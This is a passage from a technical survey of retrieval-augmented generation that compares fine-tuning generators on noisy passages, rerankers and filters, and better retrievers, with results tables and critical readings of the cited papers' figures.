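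Yoran and colleagues looked at 25 cases per dataset in which the filter gave a low score to a passage that had led to the right answer. In about half, the passage did entail the answer, so the filter was wrong. In at least a third of the rest, the passage did not strictly establish the answer, and Llama had probably combined it with what it already knew. The sentence about "the crossing" in Eskerby is this kind of partial evidence.

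The fine-tuned model did better than both alternatives on all three datasets with training data. On Natural Questions it scored 45.7 with the top search result, while the much larger Llama 2 70B, without fine-tuning, reached 42.4 at best. The larger model had the better closed-book score, 38.4 against 34.1, so the smaller model's advantage came from how it used the passages. Given random passages, the fine-tuned model did about as well as a model trained and tested without passages.

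Training on bad passages helped in fewer situations than these results suggest. Yoran and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on top search results alone. The mixed-passage model beat it by 3.2 points when the test passages were random, but by only 0.4 with low-ranked results and 0.2 with top ones. A working retriever mostly returns passages on the right subject, so training on unrelated text would add little in ordinary use. The training and test questions also came from the same datasets.

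### RankRAG: one model that ranks and answers

In *RankRAG*, Yu, Ping and colleagues (2024) trained a single model both to rerank retrieved passages and to generate answers. They reasoned that finding an answer in a passage and judging whether the passage contains one are closely related abilities, so training on each should improve the other.

They trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 in two stages. In the first, the models learned to follow general instructions from 128,000 examples of conversations, instructions and long answers. The second stage kept these examples and added four exercises, all in the same format of question, context and answer.

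| Exercise | Context | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from a good passage | One passage or document with the answer | A phrase or sentence |
| Answering among distractors | The gold passage and top BM25 results, five in all | A phrase or sentence |
| Judging one passage | One passage | "True" or "False" |
| Judging a set | The gold passage and top BM25 results, five in all | The numbers of the relevant passages |

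The third exercise treats ranking as text generation, like the pointwise method that asks a language model for a "Yes", so the model needs no extra output layer for a score. Some examples came from MS MARCO, with high-ranking BM25 results as the "False" cases. Yu and colleagues made the rest from conversations about a document, cutting the document into 150-word pieces. A piece counted as relevant if it contained more than half of the answer's four-word sequences, and irrelevant if it contained less than a tenth. The two sources together gave about 50,000 examples.

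When the system is running, it works in three steps:

1. A retriever fetches 100 candidate passages for the 8B model, or 30 for the 70B model.
2. The model reads the question with one candidate at a time. The probability that it would write "True" is that candidate's score.
3. The system keeps the best few passages, typically five, and the same model reads them together and writes the answer.

For the Eskerby question this means ten short runs that each produce one word, then an eleventh that produces the answer.

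Yu and colleagues compared the ranking step with dedicated rerankers. The table shows recall at 5 after each model reordered the same retriever's top 100 passages.

| Model | Ranking examples in training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | INSCIT (conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever alone | – | 74.9 | 89.0 | 69.6 | 47.5 | 43.4 |
| RankBERT, 110M | 503,000 | 73.5 | 88.4 | 78.7 | 54.6 | 45.6 |
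| BGE reranker, 568M | 1.6 million | 78.0 | 91.6 | 79.6 | 58.5 | 51.3 |
| RankLLaMA, 8B | 503,000 | 77.8 | 91.2 | 80.1 | 57.1 | 57.8 |
| ChatQA-1.5, 8B | none | 68.2 | 85.4 | 67.3 | 37.4 | 32.3 |
| RankRAG, 8B | 50,000 | 80.3 | 93.2 | 81.6 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

RankLLaMA is the fairest comparison because it is the same size as RankRAG and was trained on ten times as many ranking examples. It still trailed RankRAG by 0.5 to 3.1 points. The BGE reranker beat RankRAG only on HotpotQA, which was part of BGE's training data. ChatQA-1.5, which had learned to answer from passages but not to rank them, put them in a worse order than the retriever had. So an 8B generator does not automatically recognise the passages it needs, but training on only 5,000 ranking examples gave most of the improvement.

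The answers improved as well. Over nine datasets, RankRAG 8B averaged 52.6, against 49.6 for ChatQA-1.5 and 40.8 for the standard instruction-tuned Llama 3. The 70B version averaged 56.1, against 53.6 for ChatQA-1.5, but scored lower on the conversational dataset TopiOCQA, 52.8 against 55.6. On five biomedical datasets, the 8B version averaged 63.95 with no biomedical training, against 59.96 for ChatQA-1.5.

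Most of this lead came from the ranking step. When Yu and colleagues skipped it and gave the trained 8B model the retriever's own top passages, the average fell to 49.8, level with ChatQA-1.5. On PopQA, exact match fell from 57.6 to 49.3. Removing the training on answering among distractors lowered the average by only 1.0 point. RankRAG is therefore good evidence that one model can both filter passages and generate answers, but weaker evidence that a trained generator can do without a filter. RankRAG's own filter discards 95 of the 100 candidates before the answering step, which cannot recover them.

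Reranking also takes time. With 20 to 100 candidates, it raised exact match by 5.9% to 9.1% on three tasks and added 0.9 to 6 times the original processing time.

The scores penalise abstention. GPT-4 models sometimes declined to answer when the passages lacked the information, and GPT-4-turbo's exact-match score on HotpotQA fell from 26.6 without passages to 8.1 with them. Part of RankRAG's lead over those models comes from answering where they abstained. The scores also measure only accuracy, not whether the passages supported RankRAG's answers.

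### InstructRAG: writing the sorting out

A model trained only to produce the right answer from mixed passages doesn't show how it sorts them. Two projects from 2023 had already tried to make this sorting visible. In *Chain-of-Note*, the model writes a short note on each passage before it answers. In *Self-RAG*, the model produces special tokens that control when it retrieves and record its judgments of the passages. It learns to produce these tokens from labels that GPT-4 supplied.

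Wei, Chen and Meng (2024), in *InstructRAG*, had the model produce its own training material. The method has three steps:

1. For each training question with a known answer, a retriever fetches five passages, or ten for one multi-hop dataset.
2. Llama 3 8B receives the question, the passages and the known answer. Its instructions are to identify the useful passages and explain how they lead to the answer. The result is called a rationale.
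3. The same model then trains to write that rationale from the question and passages alone.

A rationale for the Eskerby question might read, "Passage 1 gives a planned date, passage 2 is about the original opening, and passage 4 reports the reopening in May 2001." To check the rationales, Wei and colleagues searched them for the known answer. When at least one passage contained that answer, 98% of the rationales did too. Developers who cannot train a model can put a few rationales in its prompt as examples.

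The table shows accuracy for Llama 3 8B on five datasets, with all passages taken from Wikipedia. Wei and colleagues trained the competing versions themselves, including one that follows the mixed-passage method of Yoran and colleagues.

| Training | PopQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | 2WikiMultiHopQA | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, closed-book | 22.8 | 69.4 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 30.6 |
| None, with passages | 62.3 | 71.4 | 56.8 | 43.4 | 40.0 |
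| Answers only, with retrieved passages | 61.0 | 73.9 | 56.6 | 56.1 | 43.8 |
| Mixed relevant and irrelevant passages | 56.5 | 71.5 | 54.2 | 54.7 | 40.5 |
| Self-RAG | 55.8 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 32.9 | 36.9 |
| Rationales (InstructRAG) | 66.2 | 78.5 | 65.7 | 57.2 | 47.6 |

On PopQA and Natural Questions, training on answers alone did not improve the model, and the mixed-passage recipe made it worse, so exposure to noisy passages is evidently not enough by itself. Training on rationales improved every score.

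Some of that improvement comes from how Wei and colleagues measured it. They counted an output as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it, which favours longer outputs such as rationales. When GPT-4o judged the answers to Natural Questions instead, InstructRAG's lead over the model trained on answers alone fell from 9.1 points to 4.6 (69.7 against 65.1).

In another of their tests, Llama wrote the rationales without seeing any passages, so it could explain the answer only from memory. Training on these rationales gave a score of 64.5 on PopQA, compared with 66.2 for the full method and 61.0 for training on answers alone, so about two-thirds of the gain remained. On ASQA, which asks for long answers, a little over a third remained. Part of the benefit seems to come from practice in writing explained answers rather than from learning to sort evidence.

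ASQA also has a measure closer to faithfulness, citation recall, which is the share of an answer's statements that its cited passages support. The untrained model scored 66.4 with passages, and the model trained on rationales scored 70.5. The untrained model scored higher than both, at 74.1, when its prompt included rationales.

Wei and colleagues then tested InstructRAG on kinds of questions that the model had not trained on. They moved from PopQA's short answers to ASQA's long ones, from ASQA to PopQA, and from PopQA to multi-hop questions, and InstructRAG beat the baselines each time. In the prompt-only version, examples from ASQA worked better on PopQA questions than PopQA's own examples did, perhaps because ASQA's answers explain more. Every dataset draws on Wikipedia, so these tests changed the form of the questions much more than the subject.

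Wei and colleagues also tested the model trained on PopQA on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With retrieved material, it solved 64.6% at the first attempt, compared with 59.8% for the original Llama, a difference of eight problems. It also did slightly better than the original without retrieved material. They link the improvement to the explanatory comments that the trained model writes in its code, which has little to do with ignoring bad passages.

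Unlike a bare answer, a rationale gives the user something to check. But the model learns from explanations it wrote with the correct answer already in the prompt. This is close to the post-rationalisation that Wallat and colleagues found in citations, so the answer may not have come from the passage a rationale names, even if the rationale is convincing.

### Sorting inside the network

Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ReFilter*, weight the evidence token by token and leave the generator's own parameters frozen, or unchanged. The retrieved text does not go into the prompt. A small encoder turns each of its tokens into a vector c, and a gate compares that vector with h, the generator's internal vector for the last token it has read:

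γⱼ = σ(w · [cⱼ ; h] + a)

Here w and a are learned, and σ squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1. For the Eskerby question, the gate should ideally be near 1 for the tokens of "May 2001" and near 0 for the soup recipe. The system multiplies each token's vector by its gate and by a learned weight μⱼ for its position in the retrieved text. It then adds everything up, normalises the sum, and adds the result to h:

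h′ = h + α · LayerNorm(Σⱼ μⱼ γⱼ cⱼ)

The number α, also learned, sets the overall strength. Training rewards correct answers and slightly penalises the average gate size, which pushes gates towards zero for tokens that do not help.

Chen and colleagues trained the module on 150,000 general examples and tested it on other question sets, including five in biomedicine. The module had the best average with every generator they tried, but the margins were small. With Qwen2.5-14B, its average F1 on four general datasets was 35.64, compared with 33.27 for the same model without retrieved text. On the biomedical sets, its largest lead over the strongest rival was 1.78 points. One possible reason is that the generator receives up to 768 tokens of evidence as a single vector, which can hardly preserve exact wording.

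Their ablation tests, which remove one component at a time, also leave some doubt about how much the model sorts the evidence. With a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, removing the gate lowered scores by 0.81 points on average, and removing the mask lowered them by 3.03. If the mask is the position weight μ, as the paper's terms suggest, then a fixed preference for certain positions helped more than the gate's judgment about each question.

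In *UNREAL*, Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues (2026) also start from the idea that a generator's internal vectors already contain information about relevance, and they use it to search a whole collection. They found that vectors from an untrained model's attention layers picked out the passage with the answer more often than chance. Their system strengthens this signal with fewer than 500,000 trained parameters and leaves the model frozen.

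The model first processes each of 21 million Wikipedia passages separately, and the system stores vectors from one of its middle layers. When a question arrives, the model reads the passages that BM25 ranks highest, then the question, then a few learned "retrieval tokens". The vectors at those tokens, combined across layers, become the search query. The system compares this query with the stored vectors and puts the text of the best-matching passages in a prompt for the same model to answer from.

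Kinderman and colleagues counted a search as successful only if the top ten results held all the evidence a question needed. By that measure, UNREAL succeeded on 73.2% of the HotpotQA questions, while the best combination of retriever and reranker managed 49.1%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, UNREAL reached 60.1% and the best combination 31.7%. The method suits these multi-hop questions because the model forms its query after reading some initial results, so a name in one passage can guide the search for the next. Provence misses such links because it reads each passage alone.

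With five passages in the prompt, UNREAL reached an exact match of 52.6 on HotpotQA, compared with 43.3 for the best retriever with a reranker. The model scored 28.5 without passages and 64.3 with perfect evidence. On the harder MuSiQue, UNREAL scored 16.9 and the model with perfect evidence scored 47.5, so most of the possible gain was not achieved.

UNREAL supports the claim that a generator's own representations are good for choosing evidence, but not the claim that the generator should receive everything and sort as it reads. Kinderman and colleagues tried both approaches with the same type of frozen model on NoLiMa, a test in which the question and the relevant sentence share no key words. Accuracy was 1.0% with the full 128,000-token text in the prompt and 24.83% with only the selected passages.

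### How training can backfire

Training can also make a model worse at handling irrelevant text. The Russian company Yandex reports this problem with its 80-billion-parameter model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). To teach the model to use long prompts, Yandex added synthetic questions to its training data, along with documents that contained the answers. The model scored higher on long-document tests but came to rely too heavily on whatever documents it received.

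The developers measured this by asking factual questions twice, once with no documents and once with documents on related subjects that did not contain the answer. The irrelevant documents cut the score by 30% to 40% in relative terms. After the developers added training questions with irrelevant documents, the drop shrank to 10%. Yandex gives no absolute scores, so the drop in points is unknown. Yoran and colleagues saw a similar effect without any training: Llama 2 scored more than two points lower on average when the examples in its prompt all came with good passages than when they came with none.

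In the Yandex test, the model could do well only by ignoring the documents and answering from memory, so the recovery was in accuracy, not faithfulness.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training models that reason at length before they answer. Their training set mixes questions with random documents, unrelated chat histories and hard distractors. Some questions also come with a hint that points to the useful information. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to reproduce a given answer and its source. In reinforcement learning, the models produced their own attempts, and training made the rewarded ones more likely.

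One version used what Lee and colleagues call an outcome reward, given only for a correct final answer. A model can earn it by remembering the answer or guessing, without finding the evidence. Lee and colleagues therefore added the Rationale-Aware Reward, or RARE. The model marks part of its reasoning as its reference, and the attempt earns an extra reward if a second model judges that this part copies or paraphrases the useful information.

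Lee and colleagues tested the models on eleven tasks with hard distractors. Only three involve retrieved passages, and the others cover reasoning, the use of software tools, and alignment. They average the eleven scores with a harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the lowest scores. The table adds a plain mean of their scores on the three retrieval tasks.

| Model and tasks | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and RARE |
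|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, all eleven | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, retrieval | 26.5 | 18.4 | 27.4 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, all eleven | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, retrieval | 18.4 | 16.5 | 36.1 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, all eleven | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, retrieval | 48.3 | 30.4 | 51.4 | 53.2 |

On the retrieval tasks, supervised fine-tuning hurt all three models, while reinforcement learning helped them. RARE improved Qwen3-4B by about three points on those tasks, much less than its average gain over all eleven tasks. For the DeepSeek model, the outcome reward worked better alone.

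Some of the paper's figures should be treated with caution. With random documents in place of hard distractors, the paper reports an average of 55.5 for Qwen3-4B after RARE training, a 55% improvement on the untrained model's 35.7. But the harmonic mean of the eleven scores in that row is 44.6, which makes the improvement 25%. RARE still comes first, ahead of the outcome reward at 38.1. The untrained models' averages under hard distractors also differ between the paper's benchmark results and its training comparison. Qwen3-4B averages 32.7 in the benchmark results but 24.6 in the training comparison, while the 30B model averages 35.0 and 41.6. Against the higher baseline, the gain for Qwen3-4B would nearly disappear.

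Lee and colleagues blame the losses from supervised fine-tuning on catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites abilities the model already had. Yoran and colleagues saw no such collapse, but they trained an older model on about a thousand questions from the same datasets they tested it on. Lee and colleagues used general training data and models that depend on long chains of reasoning. Such models probably have more abilities that fine-tuning can overwrite.

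Liu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why filtering and reasoning might conflict. Attention gives each pair of tokens i and j a score xᵢᵀWxⱼ, where W is a learned matrix, and these scores determine how much information flows between them. Fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW, which adds xᵢᵀΔWxⱼ to the score. To make the model ignore irrelevant tokens, this addition must be strongly negative for them. To keep its established way of weighing the relevant tokens against each other, the addition must be nearly the same for all of those. They prove that if the new attention weights stay within a factor of 1 ± ε of the ideal, then over the relevant tokens

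max(xᵢᵀΔWxⱼ) − min(xᵢᵀΔWxⱼ) ≲ ln(1/(1 − ε))

For ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.1, so one matrix has to separate relevant from irrelevant tokens by a wide margin while treating the relevant ones almost identically.

Their remedy passes the addition x through a curve, 5·tanh(x) in their illustration, before adding it to the score. Additions of 1 and −1 become 3.8 and −3.8, so the gap between a relevant and an irrelevant token grows from 2 to 7.6. Additions of 2 and 3 become 4.8 and 5.0, so two relevant tokens end up close. Very large additions pass through unchanged, so the model can still learn to distinguish among the most relevant tokens. Liu and colleagues report that models trained this way handle noise better on several benchmarks.

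The proof assumes that the original attention pattern, minus the noise, is ideal. Training might find a different pattern that does both jobs well. Liu and colleagues reply that a network of limited capacity does worse at two tasks when each needs different information, but this is a general tendency, not part of the proof.

They also point out that most generators read from left to right and are given the passages before the question. The model therefore processes every passage before it reaches the question, and can only sort them while it reads the question's few tokens. Putting the question first would remove this limitation without any training.

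### What this route costs

Chirkova and colleagues object to the computation that retraining takes, and each new generator requires it again. Training the 8B version of RankRAG took ten hours on 32 high-end GPUs, and that training does not carry over to the next model. UNREAL avoids retraining the generator, but its stored vectors come from the generator's own layers, so changing the generator means processing all 21 million passages again.

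Forgetting is harder to plan for because it can appear in tasks unrelated to retrieval. Qwen3-4B's score on competition mathematics problems with random documents in the prompt fell from 18.7 to 11.3 after supervised fine-tuning. A developer who tested only question answering would miss this, so catching it requires a broad set of tests after every round of training. Training a separate filter doesn't change the generator's abilities.

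Sorting done inside the answering model is also harder to inspect than a separate filter's output, though some methods produce output that an engineer can check. RankRAG scores every passage, ReFilter gives every token a gate value, and InstructRAG and RARE generate text that names the evidence. Plain fine-tuning on mixed passages produces no such output, so an engineer who wants to explain a wrong answer has to remove passages one at a time and rerun the question.

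## The case that better models and better retrieval make a filter unnecessary

The third position is that developers can skip most of the work of running a filter or fine-tuning a generator, for two reasons. First, a capable model can already sort the ten Eskerby passages as it reads them, without special training. Second, if passage 4 is missing from the list, only a better retriever could have supplied it.

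### Does training against noise matter less for stronger models?

In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on imperfect passages still helps as models improve. They used questions from Natural Questions, WebQuestions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Contriever, a bi-encoder, retrieved 100-word passages from Wikipedia, and the generator answered from the top five.

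Six of their training methods differ only in which passage accompanies each question. The other two add a penalty for uneven results, which the paper calls an adversarial loss. RAAT trains on one gold passage and three bad ones, and its loss is

L_max + w (L_max − L_min)²

where L_max and L_min are the largest and smallest losses among the four and w is a weight. IRM adds up the losses under several retrieval conditions, such as gold and noisy passages, then adds a multiple of their variance. The table shows exact match on Natural Questions and the average over all four sets.

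| Training | Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | Llama 2 7B, average | Llama 3 8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 30.0 | 2.2 | 34.8 |
| Gold passage, dropping questions that lack one | 32.2 | 35.2 | 35.6 | 41.4 |
| Gold passage, or the top result if there is none | 36.5 | 41.4 | 39.3 | 46.0 |
| Top result | 40.2 | 44.4 | 41.7 | 49.2 |
| Random choice from the question's own results | 38.2 | 43.4 | 41.1 | 48.3 |
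| Mix of top, low-ranked and random passages | 37.7 | 43.3 | 40.7 | 47.8 |
| Passage from another question's results | 37.1 | 42.5 | 39.8 | 45.9 |
| RAAT | 42.9 | 42.3 | 40.6 | 44.3 |
| IRM | 41.0 | 41.1 | 46.7 | 46.9 |

Ding and colleagues report the gap between the worst and best methods as a percentage of the worst score. On Natural Questions, this gap fell from 21.87% for Llama 2 to 7.90% for Llama 3. For Llama 3, training on the top search result gave the best average.

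They then compared gold and random training passages across models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Models of up to 3 billion mostly gained more from gold passages. On Natural Questions, the smallest scored 19.3 after training on gold passages and 16.3 after random ones. Larger models generally did as well or better with random passages. Mistral 7B, for example, scored 41.5 with gold and 43.9 with random. The exception was Llama 3 70B, the strongest model in the study, which scored 44.8 with gold and 43.7 with random.

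"Random" here means chosen at random from the 20 passages the retriever found for that question, so most were probably on the right subject. Llama 3 did worse with passages from another question's results, the equivalent of the Eskerby soup recipe.

Ding and colleagues suggest that stronger models' probabilities already indicate when to trust an answer. On HotpotQA, without further training, Llama 2 gave its wrong answers a higher average probability than its right ones, 95.8% against 93.8%. Llama 3 gave its right answers 97.5% and its wrong ones 91.3%.

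The gap shrank less between Llama 2 and Llama 3 than the headline figures of 21.87% and 7.90% suggest. The Llama 3 figure leaves out the worst method, which drops questions without a gold passage. Including it raises the gap to 26.1%. The Llama 2 figure does not match the paper's scores, which give a gap of 33.4% with that method and 17.6% without it. The gap therefore shrank by about a fifth with the method included and roughly halved without it. Leaving the method out could be justified because it trained on fewer questions, but the paper's figures for Qwen models include it.

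On WebQuestions, the gap for Llama 3 was still 16.94%, although that test has only 278 questions and the gap is 22 answers. From Qwen1.5 7B to Qwen2.5 7B, the gap fell from 16.73% to 10.47% on Natural Questions but rose from 9.02% to 11.19% on WebQuestions.

Even if the gap had vanished, this would not show that strong models can do without help. All eight methods fine-tune the generator on retrieved text, and their average gains over Llama 3 without this fine-tuning ranged from 6.6 to 14.4 points. Some of that gain may come from learning to give the short answers that exact-match scoring rewards. The test also used only five short passages, which are much easier to sort than fifty long ones.

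Ding and colleagues nevertheless conclude that developers with powerful models can replace elaborate document filtering with simpler retrieval. Their experiments compare ways of training the generator but include no separate filter, so they cannot show whether dropping two or three of the five passages would have helped.

### The same models with and without a filter

*Rethinking the Necessity of Adaptive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares filtered and unfiltered passages. Its filter reads ten passages together and lists the useful ones in order, or returns a code if none is useful. One version uses GPT-4, and the other is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on choices made by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The scores below are averages over three question sets: ambiguous factual questions, questions whose answers are lists, and requests for explanations.

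| Passages the generator received | Alpaca 7B | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Qwen3 8B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 18.3 | 28.2 | 34.5 | 21.9 |
| All ten | 18.0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 34.2 |
| Those the 7B filter kept | 20.2 | 26.7 | 29.8 | 35.6 | 32.8 |
| Those the GPT-4 filter kept | 20.8 | 26.6 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 33.4 |
| Best number for each question, chosen with the answer known | 33.4 | 42.2 | 44.2 | 49.1 | 45.2 |

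Alpaca, a weak early model, gained two to three points from filtering. GPT-4o gained less than one point, while GPT-3.5 and Qwen3 lost points, apparently because the filter dropped evidence they could have used. Feng and colleagues conclude that a filter protects weak models from noise, but that its main benefit for strong models is using fewer tokens.

The last row complicates this conclusion. For each question, it keeps the best result from using zero to ten reranked passages, and it scores at least 11 points higher than using all ten for every model, including GPT-4o. Part of that gain is luck, since it keeps the best of eleven attempts. But it suggests that the choice of passages still matters to strong models, and that the filters in the study were not good enough to take advantage of it.

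GPT-4o also scored nearly as well with no passages as with ten. A model that already knows most of the answers will look robust to bad passages, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would answer questions about a company's private files.

### What strong models still fail to ignore

Tests with hard distractors are the best evidence against the claim that capable models don't need a filter. On NoisyBench, the benchmark from Lee and colleagues' *Lost in the Noise*, models that score high on clean prompts score much lower when the prompt also contains such distractors. Yandex found that size alone did not protect its 80-billion-parameter model either.

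*SealQA* collects factual questions for which a web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. GPT-5 with search tools answered at most 43.2% of the main set correctly, and more reasoning did not reliably help. The score is low partly because the set consists of questions on which earlier models such as GPT-4.1 scored near zero. *SealQA* also reports no score for the same questions with clean results, so NoisyBench is better evidence of harm from the passages themselves.

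These findings are compatible with those of Ding and colleagues. Their test passages came straight from a retriever, while NoisyBench deliberately puts distractors in the prompt. How often a real retriever returns passages as misleading as the Eskerby council notice depends on the collection.

### Improving the retriever instead

The second part of the argument is that a filter has less to correct when the first search is good. Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) measured this in *When Do Anchor-Based Pointwise LLM Rerankers Help?* with a reranker that gives a language model a candidate passage and an "anchor", a short summary of the top candidates. The reranker averages two scores, one from the model's preference between the two texts and one from its answer to a yes-or-no question about relevance.

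On 54 web-search questions from 2020, reranking 100 candidates from BM25 raised nDCG@10 by 0.197. With candidates from E5, a bi-encoder, the same reranker added only 0.013. E5 without reranking scored about 0.71, higher than BM25 with reranking, which scored about 0.68. On SciFact, which matches scientific claims to papers, reranking E5's results lowered the score by 0.010.

A stronger reranker, Qwen2.5 72B, restored some of the benefit, raising E5's score on SciFact from 0.799 to 0.873. This test apparently used a different sample of questions, since E5's score without reranking differs between the two tests. The gain from reranking therefore depends on how much better the reranker is than the retriever. The study measured only ranking, not the effect on answers.

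Better retrieval can come from changing settings as well as from new models. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) tuned two BM25 settings on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 830 hard research questions over about 100,000 long documents. The settings control how much a document's score rises for repeating a query word and how much it falls for being long. Changing them from their defaults, which suit short passages, raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 64% to 82% on 100 questions. They chose the settings using questions from the same benchmark, which probably inflates the gain.

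Their agent has no reranker. Each search fetches up to 1,000 documents but shows the model only excerpts of the top five, and the model can then browse further down the list or open a document. GPT-5.5 reached 83.1% accuracy this way. GPT-5 reached 74.6%, compared with 58.3% in an earlier agent that also used BM25. The cost of running the benchmark with GPT-5 fell from $400 to $95.

This is the best evidence that a capable model can do without a filter, but the same experiment shows what a filter might add. With GPT-5.5, the searches returned 94.7% of the documents the questions required. The model saw excerpts from 73.6% of them and opened or cited 58.9%. Hsu and colleagues conclude that future gains may depend on helping agents use evidence they have already found. A reranker might help by moving more of that evidence into the top five, but they did not test one.

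### Reranking for research agents

Two other studies did add rerankers on BrowseComp-Plus, with open models as the agents. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) had the small model gpt-oss-20b search with three retrievers. After each search, the 3-billion-parameter reranker monoT5 reordered the top 50 passages, and the agent received the first five.

| Retriever | Accuracy without reranking | Accuracy with reranking | Gain |
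|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 57.2% | 68.9% | 11.7 points |
| SPLADE-v3, which learns weights for words | 51.6% | 64.6% | 13.0 points |
| Qwen3-Embed-8B, a bi-encoder | 41.7% | 55.9% | 14.2 points |

As Ghosh and Chatterjee would predict, the gain was smaller where the retriever was better, but only slightly. With BM25, reranking also reduced searches per question from 31 to under 28.

*Rerank Before You Reason* (Sharifymoghaddam and Lin, 2026) paired the larger gpt-oss-120b with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which searched whole documents. At its highest reasoning setting, the agent answered 51.2% of the questions without reranking and 63.4% when a listwise reranker reordered the top 50 documents.

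Differences in the questions probably explain why these gains over a modern retriever seem to contradict the 0.013 gain that Ghosh and Chatterjee measured over E5. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored an nDCG@10 of only 0.21 on the original BrowseComp-Plus questions, while E5 scored about 0.71 on the web-search questions. On hard questions, even one of the best available retrievers can leave plenty for a reranker to fix.

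None of these studies tested a frontier model on the same retrieved results with and without a reranker. GPT-5.5 was tested only without one, and the models that used rerankers were open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

### The cost of an extra stage

A reranker also delays the start of the answer. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) reports that the widely used BGE reranker took more than 2.5 seconds per question on average, too slow for a live service. Smaller cross-encoders were faster but ranked less well. Ghosh and Chatterjee's method took about 4.5 seconds for 100 candidates with its smallest model, though they processed the candidates one at a time.

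A reranker can save more time than it adds if it shortens the prompt. In *RAGMark* (2026), a reranker took about 24 milliseconds to score ten passages. Cutting the list afterwards reduced an 8-billion-parameter generator's time to first token from 322 to 165 milliseconds.

*Less can be more* (2026) finds that the slowest stage can shift between the reranker and the generator, depending on how fast questions arrive and how many candidates are reranked. An operator who tests one question at a time could miss this shift.

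For agents, the balance depends on how long the model reasons. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin measured the average time per question with gpt-oss-120b:

| Reasoning setting | No reranking | Top 50 reranked |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 seconds | 15.2 seconds |
| Medium | 9.0 seconds | 60.0 seconds |
| High | 184.7 seconds | 150.7 seconds |

At the high setting, reranking saved time because the agent made fewer searches and the two models could work in parallel. Medium reasoning with reranking was also more accurate than high reasoning without it (58.0% against 51.2%) and took a third of the time. For a quick question at the low setting, however, reranking made the wait nineteen times as long.

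Using a filter also means choosing its settings. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested five models with seven combinations of the number of candidates and the number of passages kept. On HotpotQA, the best number of candidates differed from model to model. On another multi-hop dataset, all five models did best with the largest combination, which kept 24 of 128 candidates.

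Much of the memory and computation needed to run a filter comes from using two models, since both have to stay loaded and both read the same passages. *Glance* (Metinov and Arziev, 2026) avoids this by having the generator do the ranking. Its 9-billion-parameter model reads all the candidates once and stores the result. Short probes use that result to score each passage, and the model can also use it to write the answer. The ranking component needs about 0.1 gigabytes of extra memory and 39 minutes of training. Its nDCG@10 was 0.741 on SciFact and 0.345 on NFCorpus, a set of nutrition questions, compared with 0.721 and 0.326 for a BGE reranker. Metinov and Arziev tested ranking on only these two sets.

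## How much irrelevant text harms answers

Whether it is worth adding a filter, fine-tuning the model or improving the retriever depends on how much irrelevant passages harm answers. The first measurements, from 2023 and 2024, used models that are now several generations old, and their results seemed to conflict.

### The early results

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, tested arithmetic rather than retrieval. They added a sentence that did not change the answer to each of 100 school problems. In one problem, Jeanne needs tickets for three rides, and the added sentence gives the distance her neighbor rides to the bus station every day. OpenAI's Codex model, with a worked example in its prompt, solved 95% of the original problems but 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved only 6% of the problems in every altered version.

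Codex solved 63.1% of the problems when the added sentence was on the topic of the problem and 80.7% when it was about something else, such as a person's shoe size. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised the overall score from 72.4% to 77.8%, and a majority vote over 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%. Shi and colleagues picked problems that at least one of their prompting methods could already solve, which probably makes the drop in accuracy look a little steeper than it would on a random sample. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated problems with controlled amounts of irrelevant information and still found a significant effect on both the models' reasoning steps and their arithmetic.

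In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of irrelevant text in retrieval. They put the gold passage for each of 10,000 Natural Questions queries in the prompt and added either hard distractors, which were high-ranking search results without the answer, or random Wikipedia passages. The table shows Llama 2 7B's accuracy when the gold passage came last, next to the question.

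| Passages added | Hard distractors | Random passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 52.2 |
| 14 | 41.2 | 58.6 |
| 18 | 37.8 | 55.9 |

Adding a single hard distractor lowered the score by nearly 14 points. Random passages initially lowered it by almost 8 points, but with 14 of them the model scored slightly higher than with the gold passage alone. MPT's score rose from 21.5 to 29.1 with eight random passages, while Falcon's fell from 43.3 to 37.0. The position of the gold passage also mattered. When it came first, far from the question, adding 18 random passages reduced Llama 2's score to 34.7.

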